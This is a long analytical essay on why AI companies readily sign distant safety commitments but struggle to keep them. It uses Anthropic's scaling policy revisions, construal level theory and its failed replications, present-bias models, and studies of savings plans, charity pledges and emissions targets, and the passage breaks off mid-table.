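# Why distant AI safety commitments are easy to agree on and hard to carry out

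## How distance could make a promise easier to sign and harder to keep

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies and governments to limit the dangers of advanced AI systems. Many require little at signing because the demanding part lies years ahead or depends on an ability that no AI model yet has. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has only narrower promises to delay, which depend on what competitors do.

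Distance might make a promise easier to sign, since nobody has to give anything up that week. It might also reduce follow-through, which here means doing what one promised, by the time and to the standard set in the original promise. Either effect could exist without the other. For example, a company might sign distant promises readily and then keep them. Promises also fail for ordinary reasons, such as when keeping them becomes more burdensome, a rival pulls ahead, the wording is too loose to bind anyone, or nobody checks.

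### Dates, conditions and vagueness

A distant-horizon commitment is a promise whose main burden comes years after signing, or only once AI reaches a capability it does not yet have. Some are dated commitments, which fall due on a calendar date. Others are if-then commitments, which fall due when a stated condition is met, such as a model crossing a capability threshold.

A date makes a promise easy to check, because anyone can see whether the deadline has passed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished on October 6, 2026. This was a soft promise, since the company describes its roadmap items as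 public goals and not hard commitments, and it was hardly a distant one, since the deadline was less than a year away.

The pause promise was an if-then commitment. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and a model that reached the next level would trigger the stricter set. Nobody knew when that would happen, so the distance of the promise could only be forecast. Anthropic expected that the constraints for level three might start to matter "in the next year or two", and it only speculated about level four and above. Someone also has to judge whether a model has reached the next level. Anthropic (2026), explaining the February rewrite, reported that some of its models had clearly approached the thresholds, but that it remained substantially unsure whether they had crossed them.

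An if-then commitment may also never fall due, and psychologists treat this uncertainty as a kind of distance. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues list four kinds in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*: distance in time, in space, between people, and between the actual and the possible. They note that these tend to go together, so events in the far future also feel less certain. A promise about an AI system that nobody has built is distant in at least two of these ways.

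Vagueness often accompanies distance, but the two should be considered separately. Anthropic defined levels two and three in detail and left the later ones largely undefined. It said in 2026 that the right safeguards were hard to specify for models "still several generations away". In that case, the distance produced the vagueness. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about climate targets, which tend to be abstract and uncertain as well as remote. They also cite goal-setting research in which success depends more on specific, detailed goals than on abstract ones.

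A distant promise might fail only because it was vague, in which case an equally vague promise about next month would have failed too. A pledge to spend a fixed sum on safety research by 2030 is distant but specific, while a pledge to act responsibly at next month's product launch is near but vague. If companies mostly honoured the first kind of pledge and ignored the second, distance would not be the cause of the failures.

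### Construal level theory

Construal level theory, which Trope and Liberman set out in *Temporal Construal* (2003), gives one psychological reason to expect distance to matter. A construal is the way a person pictures an event. According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly, by their purpose, and near events concretely, by their practical demands. In Trope and Liberman's example, the same act can be described as "helping another person" or as handing a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. People are more likely to think of it as helping another person when it is far off.

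Trope and Liberman distinguish an action's desirability, or how good its outcome would be, from its feasibility, or how easy that outcome is to reach. Desirability concerns the action's purpose, while feasibility concerns the practical details. This implies that people will judge a distant action mainly by its desirability and a near one mainly by its feasibility.

A company board might consider, three years ahead, whether it would halt training if its safeguards were not ready. The directors think about the halt's purpose, preventing a catastrophe, and agree to it. Three years later they have a half-trained model, customers with contracts, and a rival launching in two weeks. Now they have to discuss which training runs to stop, for how long, and what to tell the customers. Support for the halt is likely to fall as they consider these demands, even if no director has learned anything new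 about AI. This is called a preference reversal, which means favouring an action while it is distant and rejecting it when it is due, with nothing else changed.

According to the theory, distance should make an action more appealing only when its purpose is more attractive than its practicalities. When the purpose is dull and the execution easy, distance should make the action less appealing. A promise to file a short form every quarter, for example, should gain nothing from a five-year delay. Most AI safety promises have an admirable purpose and an awkward execution, so distance should make them easier to sign and harder to keep.

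Trope and Liberman suggest that people learn to think of far-off things in outline because the details usually become available only near the time, and people can usually put off deciding until then. They keep this habit even when they already have the details and the decision is final.

This differs from optimism. An optimist believes the task will be easy, while the person Trope and Liberman describe may know it will be hard but give that knowledge little weight because the task is far off. Such a person learns little from experience. Finding that the last promise was harder to keep than expected can correct an optimist's beliefs, but this person already knew the task would be hard, so the next distant promise looks just as attractive. If companies behave the same way, struggling to keep one set of pledges would do little to make them more cautious about signing the next.

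Trope and Liberman support the theory with experiments, many of them on students' choices. Wang and colleagues question how widely the theory applies, because the studies behind it typically used fairly simple materials, whereas opinions on a large public problem also involve values, emotions and trust in the source. A person can also switch between an abstract and a concrete picture of the same thing from one moment to the next, and Wang and colleagues find no clear evidence that messages designed to shift the picture have lasting effects. Companies also make decisions differently from students, since they employ lawyers and finance staff whose job is to worry about feasibility, however far off a commitment is.

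### Present bias

Economists have a separate explanation, present bias, which concerns how people weigh outcomes rather than how they picture them. Present bias means giving immediate costs and benefits extra weight over all later ones. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) introduces it with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, then moves the same choice a week into the future. A present-biased person tends to pick the short massage when choosing for today and the long one when choosing for next week.

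When a task is unpleasant, the same pattern leads people to put it off. Living Economics' *Doing It Now or Later*, a summary of work by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, gives the example of a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. When April 1 arrives, most would rather wait and work the eight hours.

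In the usual formula, a payoff of x is worth x now and βδ^t·x after a delay of t years. The factor δ (delta) is ordinary discounting, which reduces the payoff's value by the same proportion for each year of delay. The factor β (beta) reduces the value of any delayed payoff once, by the same proportion however long the delay. When β = 1, only ordinary exponential discounting remains. In an illustration of Laibson's, the discount is about 50% between the present and the next period, and about 5% from one future period to the next.

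Suppose a safeguard will cost a company $80 million in year 3 and bring it a benefit worth $100 million in year 4. The values of β and δ are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI company.

| Signer | Value as seen today | Value as seen in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 0.7 × 100 − 0.7 × 80 = +14 | 0.7 × 100 − 80 = −10 |
| Ordinary discounting (β = 1, δ = 0.9) | 0.9⁴ × 100 − 0.9³ × 80 ≈ +7 | 0.9 × 100 − 80 = +10 |

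Today, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the safeguard looks worthwhile. In year 3 the cost is immediate and counts in full, while the benefit is still a year off and still shrunk. The present-biased signer therefore promises in good faith and backs out in year 3. The signer with ordinary discounting also cares less about everything distant, but keeps the promise because they weigh year 3 against year 4 the same way whenever they make the comparison.

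Whether the bias does any damage depends on the cost when the promise comes due. With β = 0.7, δ = 1 and a benefit of 100, the company signs if that cost is below 100 but follows through only if it is below 70. It therefore signs and then reverses only when the cost is between 70 and 100.

The length of the delay hardly matters in this model, as long as the cost isn't immediate. A signer with δ = 1 values the safeguard at +14 whether the cost falls in year 1 or year 10, provided the benefit comes a year later. A promise due next year is therefore as easy to sign as one due in a decade. Under construal level theory, by contrast, the further off the promise is, the more abstractly the signer should picture it.

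The example also depends on the company valuing the full benefit of 100, but much of the benefit of an AI safeguard goes to the public. If the company counts only 60 of the 100 as its own, the safeguard is worth 0.7 × (60 − 80) = −14 today, and a present-biased company would refuse to sign. If it signs anyway, it must gain something else by signing.

### Cheap talk

A company might sign a distant promise for the goodwill it earns. Cheap talk, meaning a statement that is easy to make and easy to break, can explain such promises even if companies have no bias. Suppose that signing earns a company 5 in goodwill with regulators, customers and recruits, but carries a 5% chance of losing 80 later. Signing is then worth 5 − 0.05 × 80 = +1, so even a perfectly consistent company signs. It would stop signing if the chance of that loss rose above 6.25%.

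A chance this small can arise in more than one way. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the dangerous capability ever appears and a 10% chance that anybody then holds the company to its promise, which together make 5%. Distance plausibly lowers the chance of enforcement, because the company has more time to revise the wording and the officials who obtained the promise may leave office before it comes due. Discounting also makes signing more attractive. With an annual discount factor of δ = 0.9, an expected cost of 4 that falls five years from now counts as about 2.4, which raises the value of signing from 1 to about 2.6.

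This can happen without anyone lying. The employees who draft a safety policy may mean every word of it, but the company as a whole faces these payoffs and will act on them when the commitment falls due.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Under all three accounts, a company signs early and retreats late. The accounts differ on what the company should want when it signs. One way to test them is to look at its attitude to a binding device, which is something that penalizes or prevents breaking the promise, such as a law, a contract with a penalty, or an outside auditor with the power to stop a release.

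Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that people whose preferences shift as the moment approaches have a motive to restrict their own later choices, for instance by holding an asset that they can only sell with a period's notice. But they have to know about the shift, so O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguish sophisticated people from naive ones. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of Duke University lecture slides, defines both groups as having a β below 1, but sophisticated people realise that they will be inconsistent, while naive people wrongly believe that they won't be.

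In the safeguard example, the present-biased company prefers to drop the safeguard in year 3 because going ahead is worth −10. A penalty of more than 10 for dropping it would change the decision. A sophisticated company sees this in advance and would give up as much as 14 today to have the penalty in place. A naive company sees no need for a penalty but has little reason to object to one that is free to set up, since it expects never to incur it. The cheap talker should oppose the penalty, because if it guarantees that the company must carry out the safeguard whenever the dangerous capability appears, signing is worth 5 − 0.5 × 80 = −35.

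A company's refusal to bind itself is only limited evidence that its promise was insincere. A sincere company that does not know which safeguards will make sense in three years also has a reason to stay flexible, and that reason gets stronger as the horizon lengthens. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member contrasted the more flexible 2026 policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses and the Sirens. An executive said one-sided commitments made no sense with competitors racing ahead. An insincere company could say both things, but so could one that had meant its promise and come to think it was a mistake. A company's request for a binding device is better evidence of its intentions, because an insincere company has so little to gain from one.

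The timing of a retreat is also evidence of its cause. The present-bias formula predicts no retreat until the cost is immediate, so it doesn't explain a signer who backs out two years early, unless expensive preparations have already begun. Construal level theory allows for a gradual loss of enthusiasm as the practical details come into focus. A signer whose promise was cheap talk should lose interest when it becomes more likely to be held to it, for example when tests show models close to the threshold or when a legislature starts writing the promise into law. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that naive people put off tasks with immediate costs, and that a small present bias can severely harm them but not sophisticated people. If its promise had no deadline, a naive company would keep sincerely announcing the safeguard for next quarter.

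One could also change how the promise is made, by having the signers work out beforehand which launch they would postpone and who would tell the investors. If construal level theory is right, some of them should lose their enthusiasm at that point, and the promises that remain should be easier to keep. The exercise should make no difference to a present-biased signer who already knew that the cost was 80. It would bother a cheap talker only if the extra detail made a breach easier to spot.

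Trope and Liberman argue that discounting cannot explain their results, because in most of the relevant experiments the attractive and unattractive features arrived at the same time, so neither was more immediate. The costs and benefits of an AI promise rarely arrive together. A pause costs money at once and brings any benefits later, so discounting and the mechanism Trope and Liberman propose may both affect a company's decision.

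A signer may also withdraw because circumstances have changed. A preference reversal requires that nothing else has changed, and in AI a great deal changes in three years. Suppose a rival's progress raises the cost of the safeguard from 80 to 130. The signer with ordinary discounting, who saw a net value of +7 at the start, now sees 0.9 × 100 − 130 = −40 and withdraws without bias or bad faith. Anthropic's own account of 2026 is of this type, citing ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no single company could meet. A broken promise is therefore weak evidence about the signer's psychology unless we know how the cost changed.

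### Four facts to look for

The public record seldom shows what signers were thinking. It does usually show, at least roughly, four things that allow one case to be compared with another:

- The horizon at signature, meaning how far off the main cost appeared to be on the day of the promise. For an if-then commitment this is the signer's forecast at the time, however the technology later developed.
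- The cost when due, in money, delay or lost ground to competitors. If companies break distant promises and keep near ones, but the distant ones were also far more expensive, the cost may explain the whole difference.
- How specific and checkable the promise was: whether it named an action, a standard and a date or threshold, and whether anyone outside the company could see if the signer had complied.
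- The outcome, which may be follow-through, late or partial performance, revision before the due date, or open breach. Some promises have not yet fallen due, and those count neither for nor against distance. Nor does a safety measure that nobody promised count as follow-through. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, nine months after it gave up the promise to pause.

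## Experiments on whether distance raises agreement

Experimenters can test whether distance raises agreement by offering two randomly chosen groups the same commitment with different start dates. If more people support the later start, the date is the likely reason. Only a few experiments do this with anything like a policy. Many more test construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events in terms of their purpose and near ones in terms of their practical demands. The theory has done badly in recent large replications, but distance could still raise agreement for other reasons, so the two kinds of evidence should be considered separately.

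### The first experiments on students

In the first of five founding studies that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". People who imagined next year more often chose the description that gave a purpose. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, put the size of the effect at d = 0.92, meaning the gap between the two groups' averages was 0.92 times the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so 0.92 is very big.

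The fourth study came closer to a real commitment because students were choosing coursework they had to hand in, which makes it better evidence than a hypothetical question. Students on a psychology course at Tel Aviv University chose two assignments, one to start immediately and one to start nine weeks later, with a week to work on each. Some assignments were easy because the reading was in Hebrew, the students' own language, while others required reading in English. Some were on an interesting topic, such as romantic love, and others on a dull one, such as the history of social psychology. Trope and Liberman report that students put ease ahead of interest when choosing the immediate assignment, but interest ahead of ease when choosing the later one.

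In the fifth study, students planned how many hours they would spend on various activities, either next week or in a week a year away. They planned 67.5 hours for next week and 81.5 hours for the distant week, about a fifth more. In the near week, students who planned more academic work planned less of everything else (a correlation of −0.42). In the distant week that trade-off disappeared (0.09). Trope and Liberman conclude that the students considered each distant activity in isolation and forgot that it would take time from the others. A company that promises part of its computing power to safety research three years ahead could make the same mistake if nobody asks which product team will lose that computing power.

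Two experiments bear on safety promises. Freitas, Salovey and Liberman found that people preferred informative but unflattering feedback when it was due in the distant future, and flattering but uninformative feedback when it was due soon. An outside audit is a form of unflattering feedback, so a company might accept one more easily if it starts in three years. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman asked people to bid for the chance to play 20 gambles. People bid most for a high chance of a small prize when the gambles were on the same day, and for a low chance of a large prize when they were two months away. Preventing an unlikely catastrophe resembles a gamble with a low chance of a large prize.

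Distance may also affect the people who receive a promise. Nussbaum, Trope and Liberman had participants read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon, then predict how its writer would behave. Some learned that the writer had been told to argue that side. They took these instructions into account when predicting what the writer would do the next day, but largely ignored them when predicting what the writer would do a year later. A regulator who makes the same error would treat a company's pledge, extracted under political pressure, as a reliable guide to what the company will do years from now.

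### The large replications

Most of this evidence comes from small samples. According to Calderon and colleagues, the typical experiment on distance and abstract thinking had 70 participants. A 2015 meta-analysis of the published studies found a medium-sized effect, but journals are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for this bias, they estimated an effect near zero.

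Calderon and colleagues therefore organised 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions to run four experiments on 11,775 people. Reviewers assessed the methods before the laboratories collected any data, a format called a registered report. Two experiments repeated earlier studies, including the one in which Liberman and Trope asked people to choose between descriptions. The other two adapted the same procedure to kinds of distance for which the organisers could find no suitable original study, one using people who differ from oneself and the other using unlikely events. A positive number in the table means that distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as construal level theory predicts.

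| Kind of distance | Participants | Comparison | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 2,973 | A nearby or distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Other people | 2,926 | A similar or dissimilar person | None | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | A 95% or 5% chance | None | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

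Only the effect of time was in the expected direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it was less than a tenth the size of the original effect. People who imagined tomorrow chose an average of 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined next year chose 9.41. An ordinary two-group experiment would need nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and no earlier experiment had that good a chance.

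The reversed result for other people seems to come from a fault in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to be more flattering, and participants chose flattering descriptions for people who resembled them. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect almost disappeared (d = 0.006).

The likelihood result matters for if-then commitments because their uncertainty might act as a second kind of distance. If people think about an event with a 5% chance no more abstractly than one with a 95% chance, then uncertainty does little to make a commitment seem more abstract. A signer could still take an unlikely obligation lightly simply because they probably won't have to meet it.

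Defenders of the theory replied in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*, the journal that published the replication. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* lists possible problems with the replication, including inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, translations that lost the original meaning, and weak or confusing ways of suggesting distance. It also reanalyzes some of the data and reports a new experiment, and both show an effect of time.

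Some of these complaints fit the data better than others. About a fifth of the people in the time experiment, a large share, failed a question about what they had just read. But when Calderon and colleagues left them out, the estimate stayed at 0.08, although the interval just included zero. Bad translations should have made the results differ between laboratories, but the results varied no more than chance would produce. The complaint about how the organisers checked their method is stronger. They asked participants how distant "next year" and "tomorrow" felt and found a big difference (d = 0.98), but each person answered about an experiment they had not taken part in. The check shows that a year sounds far away when someone asks about it directly. Participants working through a list of household chores may have paid much less attention to the date.

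A more careful procedure seems to produce a bigger effect. For *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood tested students at the University of California, Davis, and analysed 485 of them under rules fixed in advance. Each student selected the correct date one day or one year ahead, then spent a minute imagining life at that time. Those who imagined a year ahead chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25, against 12.60 for those who imagined the next day (d = 0.28). This effect is still less than a third of the 1998 figure. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished study of 897 people, by Bar-Anan, in which greater distance in time made descriptions slightly less abstract.

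*Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, discusses the replication's design and measurement, then asks psychologists to revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of judging them simply as successes or failures. Even by that more lenient standard, the theory needs a good deal of revision. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times the original size, 6,513 people in all, and 19 of the 20 failed to replicate.

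The evidence that distance affects moral judgement is also weak. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge virtuous acts more favourably when the acts are distant, which would make a far-off safety pledge look especially admirable. But the four larger studies in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found no systematic effect of distance in time.

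This evidence weakens the case for construal level theory as the main explanation of why companies sign distant promises. It counts less directly against the coursework experiment, because Calderon and colleagues tested only the theory's first step, from distance to abstract thinking, and deliberately left out its effects on decisions. Students may have accepted harder reading because it was nine weeks away, but a shift in abstract thinking of a third of one questionnaire item is unlikely to be the cause. The coursework result also needs a large replication.

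### Future lock-in

The closest test of the claim about promises varies a policy's start date and measures support for it. People often believe they should save more or burn less petrol but do not want to. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, describe this as a conflict between a deliberative "should" self and an emotional "want" self. In their four experiments, on donations, public policy and self-improvement, people were more likely to choose what they thought they should do when the choice would take effect in the distant future.

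*Beware Commitment*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the design of an experiment on whether a later start raises support for a policy. Participants read about programmes that set what people think they should do against what they want to do, including one about the price of petrol. They rated how much they thought they should support each programme and how much they wanted to, and then how strongly they would support or oppose it. Half learned that the programme would begin in the distant future, for example in two years, and half that it would begin as soon as possible. Those who expected the later start supported the programmes more strongly.

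This design has two advantages for the question about AI promises. The participants judged policies with a public benefit and a private burden, which are much closer to a safety commitment than descriptions of locking a door. The experimenters also measured support itself. Construal level theory proposes that distance produces abstract thinking, which in turn produces support. Calderon and colleagues found the first link to be very weak. But an experiment that varies the date and measures support tests whether distance raises support, whatever the mechanism. If its result is sound and distance affects abstract thinking too weakly to explain it, distance must raise support in some other way.

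Rogers and Bazerman found evidence that the "should" self thinks more abstractly than the "want" self, and concluded that this partly explains future lock-in. That part of their account is now doubtful.

Present bias can also make people more willing to agree to distant measures. Like the company with the costly safeguard in the earlier example, a driver may reject a petrol tax that starts now but support the same tax starting in two years, even if the driver pictures both equally abstractly.

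People can prefer a later start for reasons other than bias. A driver with two years' notice can buy a more efficient car or move closer to work, so the delayed tax costs less. A company with two years' notice can likewise hire security staff and redesign its release schedule. Preferring a later start is sensible in such cases and doesn't indicate whether the signer will back out.

Average support can also mislead. Suppose ten people rate a tax on a scale from −5 to +5, and eight oppose it at −4 while two support it at +4. The average is −2.4. If a two-year delay makes everybody care half as much, the ratings become −2 and +2, and the average rises to −1.2 even though nobody has changed sides. To show that distance makes people sign promises they would otherwise refuse, an experimenter has to count how many move from opposition to support.

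The policy experiment also compares only two dates, too few to tell one theory from another. Adding a third group with a start date ten years away would help, because construal level theory predicts a further rise in support, while present bias predicts little or none.

In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman looked for the same pattern in real purchases from an online grocer. As the delay between order and delivery grew, customers spent less, and a larger share of their orders went to things they thought they should eat, such as vegetables, and a smaller share to things they wanted, such as ice cream. The study compared orders by the same customer, so the result does not just reflect organised people both planning ahead and eating well. But the same customer may shop for different reasons, ordering a treat for tomorrow evening and a week's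 staples for next Thursday. Nobody assigned the delivery dates at random, so this is weaker evidence about cause than the policy experiment, but it is stronger evidence that the pattern exists outside the laboratory.

Savings plans provide a counterexample. Companies and governments often invite people to commit now and act later, expecting the delay to make the costs feel less unpleasant (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023). UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment on more than 5,000 university employees who were not contributing to their retirement plan. One group was offered the chance to start saving immediately, and the other could choose to start immediately or within the next several months. The researchers expected the second offer to work better, but it did not. In the first group, 7.5% began saving at once, compared with 5.6% of the second group, not counting those who chose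 to start later.

This is consistent with future lock-in because the employees could compare the two dates, while participants in the policy experiment saw only one. People may take an offer to start later as a sign that the matter isn't urgent, and some who would have started today may choose the later date instead. If a government lets companies adopt a safeguard either now or in three years, the later option could therefore reduce early adoption without bringing in many new signers.

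Rogers has recommended using the effect deliberately. *Help people do the right thing*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, advises charities to tell donors that their contributions will take effect in the future, which is easy to arrange when they pay by credit card. This works because the payment goes through unless the donor cancels it. A voluntary AI pledge usually has no such mechanism. Distance makes the pledge easier to sign, but when the date arrives, somebody has to decide again to carry it out.

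### When the benefit is also far away

*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), by Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, reports a survey experiment on Americans that tested the effect of delaying a policy's benefits, rather than its start. People were less supportive of a policy when its benefits would take longer to arrive, and Jacobs and Matthews attributed much of the drop to doubt that the benefits would arrive at all, rather than to impatience.

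Doubt about whether a policy's benefits will arrive reduces its appeal, just as a discount rate does. If a perfectly patient citizen thinks a benefit of 100 has a 60% chance of arriving, it is worth 60 to them. A government can do little about impatience, but it can reduce doubt by paying for a programme in advance or giving an independent body the power to enforce it.

A company finds a distant AI safety commitment easier to make because the burden of keeping it is far off, but the public has reason to value the commitment less because its benefits are also far off and uncertain. This would help explain how companies can make such promises freely without earning much trust.

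In *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (2012), Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport applied construal level theory to diplomacy. International relations scholars had mostly treated a government's time horizon as how heavily it discounts the future, with patient governments finding it easier to cooperate. Krebs and Rapport argued that distance also changes what leaders attend to, so that they consider how desirable a distant undertaking is and neglect how feasible it is. A summit declaration on AI would be a natural example. But the replications have since weakened construal level theory, so the argument would now need support from evidence about leaders themselves.

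Campaigners sometimes try to reverse the effect by making a threat seem closer. In experiments by Adrian Brügger, Thomas Morton and Suraje Dessai, presenting climate change as closer changed people's reasons for being willing to act more than it changed how willing they were. People who hear that dangerous AI is close might likewise change their reasons for supporting regulation without supporting it more strongly.

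### From survey answers to boards and ministries

None of the experiments above varied the start date of an AI policy. A direct test would ask two groups whether they support compulsory outside audits of advanced AI models, with the audits starting in three months for one group and in three years for the other. Both groups would need the same information about when dangerous models might appear. Telling people that such models are two years away instead of twenty is a separate experiment, because it changes both how much protection a policy could offer and how distant the danger feels.

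The participants also don't much resemble the people who sign AI commitments. In the 78 laboratories, half of the participants were 20 or younger, and most were women. They spent a few minutes answering and risked nothing by their answers. A chief executive who signs a pledge has advisers, competitors and shareholders, and may have negotiated the wording for weeks.

Groups do not necessarily cancel out a bias that their members share. Suppose nine directors vote independently, and each has an even chance of approving a safeguard that starts now. The board then also has an even chance of approving it. If delaying the safeguard moved each director's opinion by d = 0.08, the individual chance of approval would rise to about 53% and the chance of a majority to about 58%. With a shift of d = 0.28, the figures would be about 61% and 75%. Both effect sizes come from the questionnaires about abstract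 thinking, and nobody has shown that approval moves by the same amount. Real directors also talk before they vote. A director who asks early what the safeguard will cost could undo the effect of distance for the whole board, and a chair who wants a quick agreement could strengthen it.

Organisations can also produce the same pattern without any bias in their members. A minister who expects to leave office in two years gives up little by agreeing to something due in five. If a successor who never chose the obligation then drops it, nobody has changed their mind. Experiments that ask the same person about both dates, or compare similar people, cannot detect this, and it may matter more in governments than any psychological effect of distance.

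## Delayed pledges in savings, charity and climate policy

The experiments on distance mostly measured whether people would agree to something. In workplace saving, charitable giving and corporate climate policy, researchers have also counted how many people or companies kept a costly promise once it fell due. A payroll department carries out a savings promise by default, even if the saver does nothing on the due date, whereas a company meets an emissions target only if its managers keep choosing to spend money on it.

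### Save More Tomorrow

In the late 1990s, the economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested a savings plan at a medium-sized American manufacturing company whose employees saved little for retirement. A financial consultant first advised employees to start saving more immediately, usually by five percentage points of pay, and 28% agreed. The consultant then offered the others a delayed version, Save More Tomorrow, which would raise their saving rate by three percentage points at each pay rise until it reached a ceiling. They could leave the plan at any time.

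Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save More Tomorrow*, report that 78% of the employees offered a plan to save more with each future pay rise joined it, and that 80% of those who joined stayed through the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months. Those who left kept the rate they had reached and only stopped further increases. Employees who had earlier taken a consultant's advice to save more immediately went from 4.4% to about 9% and stayed there, so those who delayed the increase ended up saving at a higher rate.

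The second offer also tied each increase to a pay rise, so the gap between 28% and 78% does not isolate the effect of delay. Suppose an employee earns $3,000 a month and saves 3.5%, which leaves $2,895 before tax. After a 3.5% pay rise and a three-point increase in saving, she has $2,903 left. The amount she has left never falls, so the sacrifice is less noticeable as well as later. Thaler and Benartzi also did not assign the two offers at random, since everyone who heard the second had already turned down the first.

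Offering the delayed plan second may have helped. In the field experiment on university employees described earlier, people who could choose between saving now and saving later were less likely to start at once. Employees at the manufacturing company heard about the delayed plan only after refusing to start immediately, so it could not delay anyone who was ready.

In *Science*, Benartzi and Thaler (2013) describe how Save More Tomorrow works. Employees commit now to saving more later, their contributions go up when their pay does, and they stay in the plan until they reach the ceiling or opt out. Automatic deduction is the most likely reason that so many kept their promises. Once an employee has joined, the payroll department raises the deduction at every pay rise without asking again. To leave, the employee has to find out how and fill in a form. Present bias makes people put off chores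 like this, just as it makes them put off joining an ordinary savings scheme, so it helps keep them in the plan.

Employees could leave at no charge, so this was not binding like a contract with a penalty. People may still keep a promise that nobody can enforce if they can keep it by doing nothing and would need to make a little effort to break it.

Inertia preserves poor choices too. About three-quarters of the plans that enrol employees automatically start them at only 3% of income, and Benartzi warns that people can stay at that rate for years. Some would have picked a higher rate if they had been forced to choose.

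### Promises to give later

Unlike savers, who eventually get their money back, donors give theirs away. Charitable pledges are therefore closer to AI safety promises than savings commitments are, since much of the benefit goes to other people.

*Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) describes two field experiments on monthly charity donors. The charities asked them to raise their monthly donation, starting immediately, in one month or in two months. The average increase was significantly larger when donors committed to a future date, and the difference persisted when Breman checked later.

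An average increase depends on both how many donors agreed and how much each one added, so it does not show whether the delay persuaded more donors to agree or led willing donors to add more. The persistence is easier to explain. Monthly donors usually pay by automatic bank transfer, so, like the employees in Save More Tomorrow, they have to act only if they want to stop.

A charity can also accept a pledge that the donor is free to withdraw before paying. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, the economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia argue that such pledges give the charity information, even though donors often break them. Donors with different motives make different choices when they can pledge, so the charity learns something about them from those choices. In their experiment, significantly fewer people backed out when the charity thanked those who had pledged. A thank-you note costs almost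 nothing and carries no penalty, so follow-through may depend partly on whether anyone acknowledges the pledge before it is due.

Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, followed donors over time in two experiments with real donations. They found that when people want to keep their money but dislike refusing a request, the conflict leads them to want the freedom to change their minds later. A present-biased saver who understood the problem would instead want a binding commitment. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia also found a substantial minority who were tempted to give. These people plan to refuse but give when the moment comes, so a charity that asks far in advance would get fewer promises from them.

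Donors may get part of their satisfaction when they agree to give, before any money has moved. In a high-stakes donation experiment, Chopra, Falk and colleagues (2021, *Intertemporal Altruism*) could explain all their data only by assuming that people feel one kind of satisfaction when they choose to give and another when the gift has its effect.

Suppose a donor gets satisfaction worth 4 from saying yes and 7 more when the charity receives the money, and the gift costs 12. Giving today is worth 4 + 7 − 12 = −1, so the donor refuses. If the payment is a month away and the donor is present-biased, weighting future gains and losses by β = 0.7, a promise is worth 4 + 0.7 × (7 − 12) = +0.5, so the donor agrees. A month later the pleasure of saying yes is over and paying is worth 7 − 12 = −5, so the donor will back out if the charity asks again. An automatic payment will go through only if cancelling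 it would be tedious or embarrassing enough to outweigh the 5.

### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Companies that announce emissions targets can likewise receive praise immediately and face the cost of meeting them later. Many chose 2020 as the deadline, so researchers could check a large group of targets at once. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), traced what happened to the targets of 1,041 companies. They used companies' reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, and kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

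| Outcome | Companies | Share | What the company reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | It had reached the target, in 2020 or earlier |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | It was still reporting on the target in 2021 but had not reached it |
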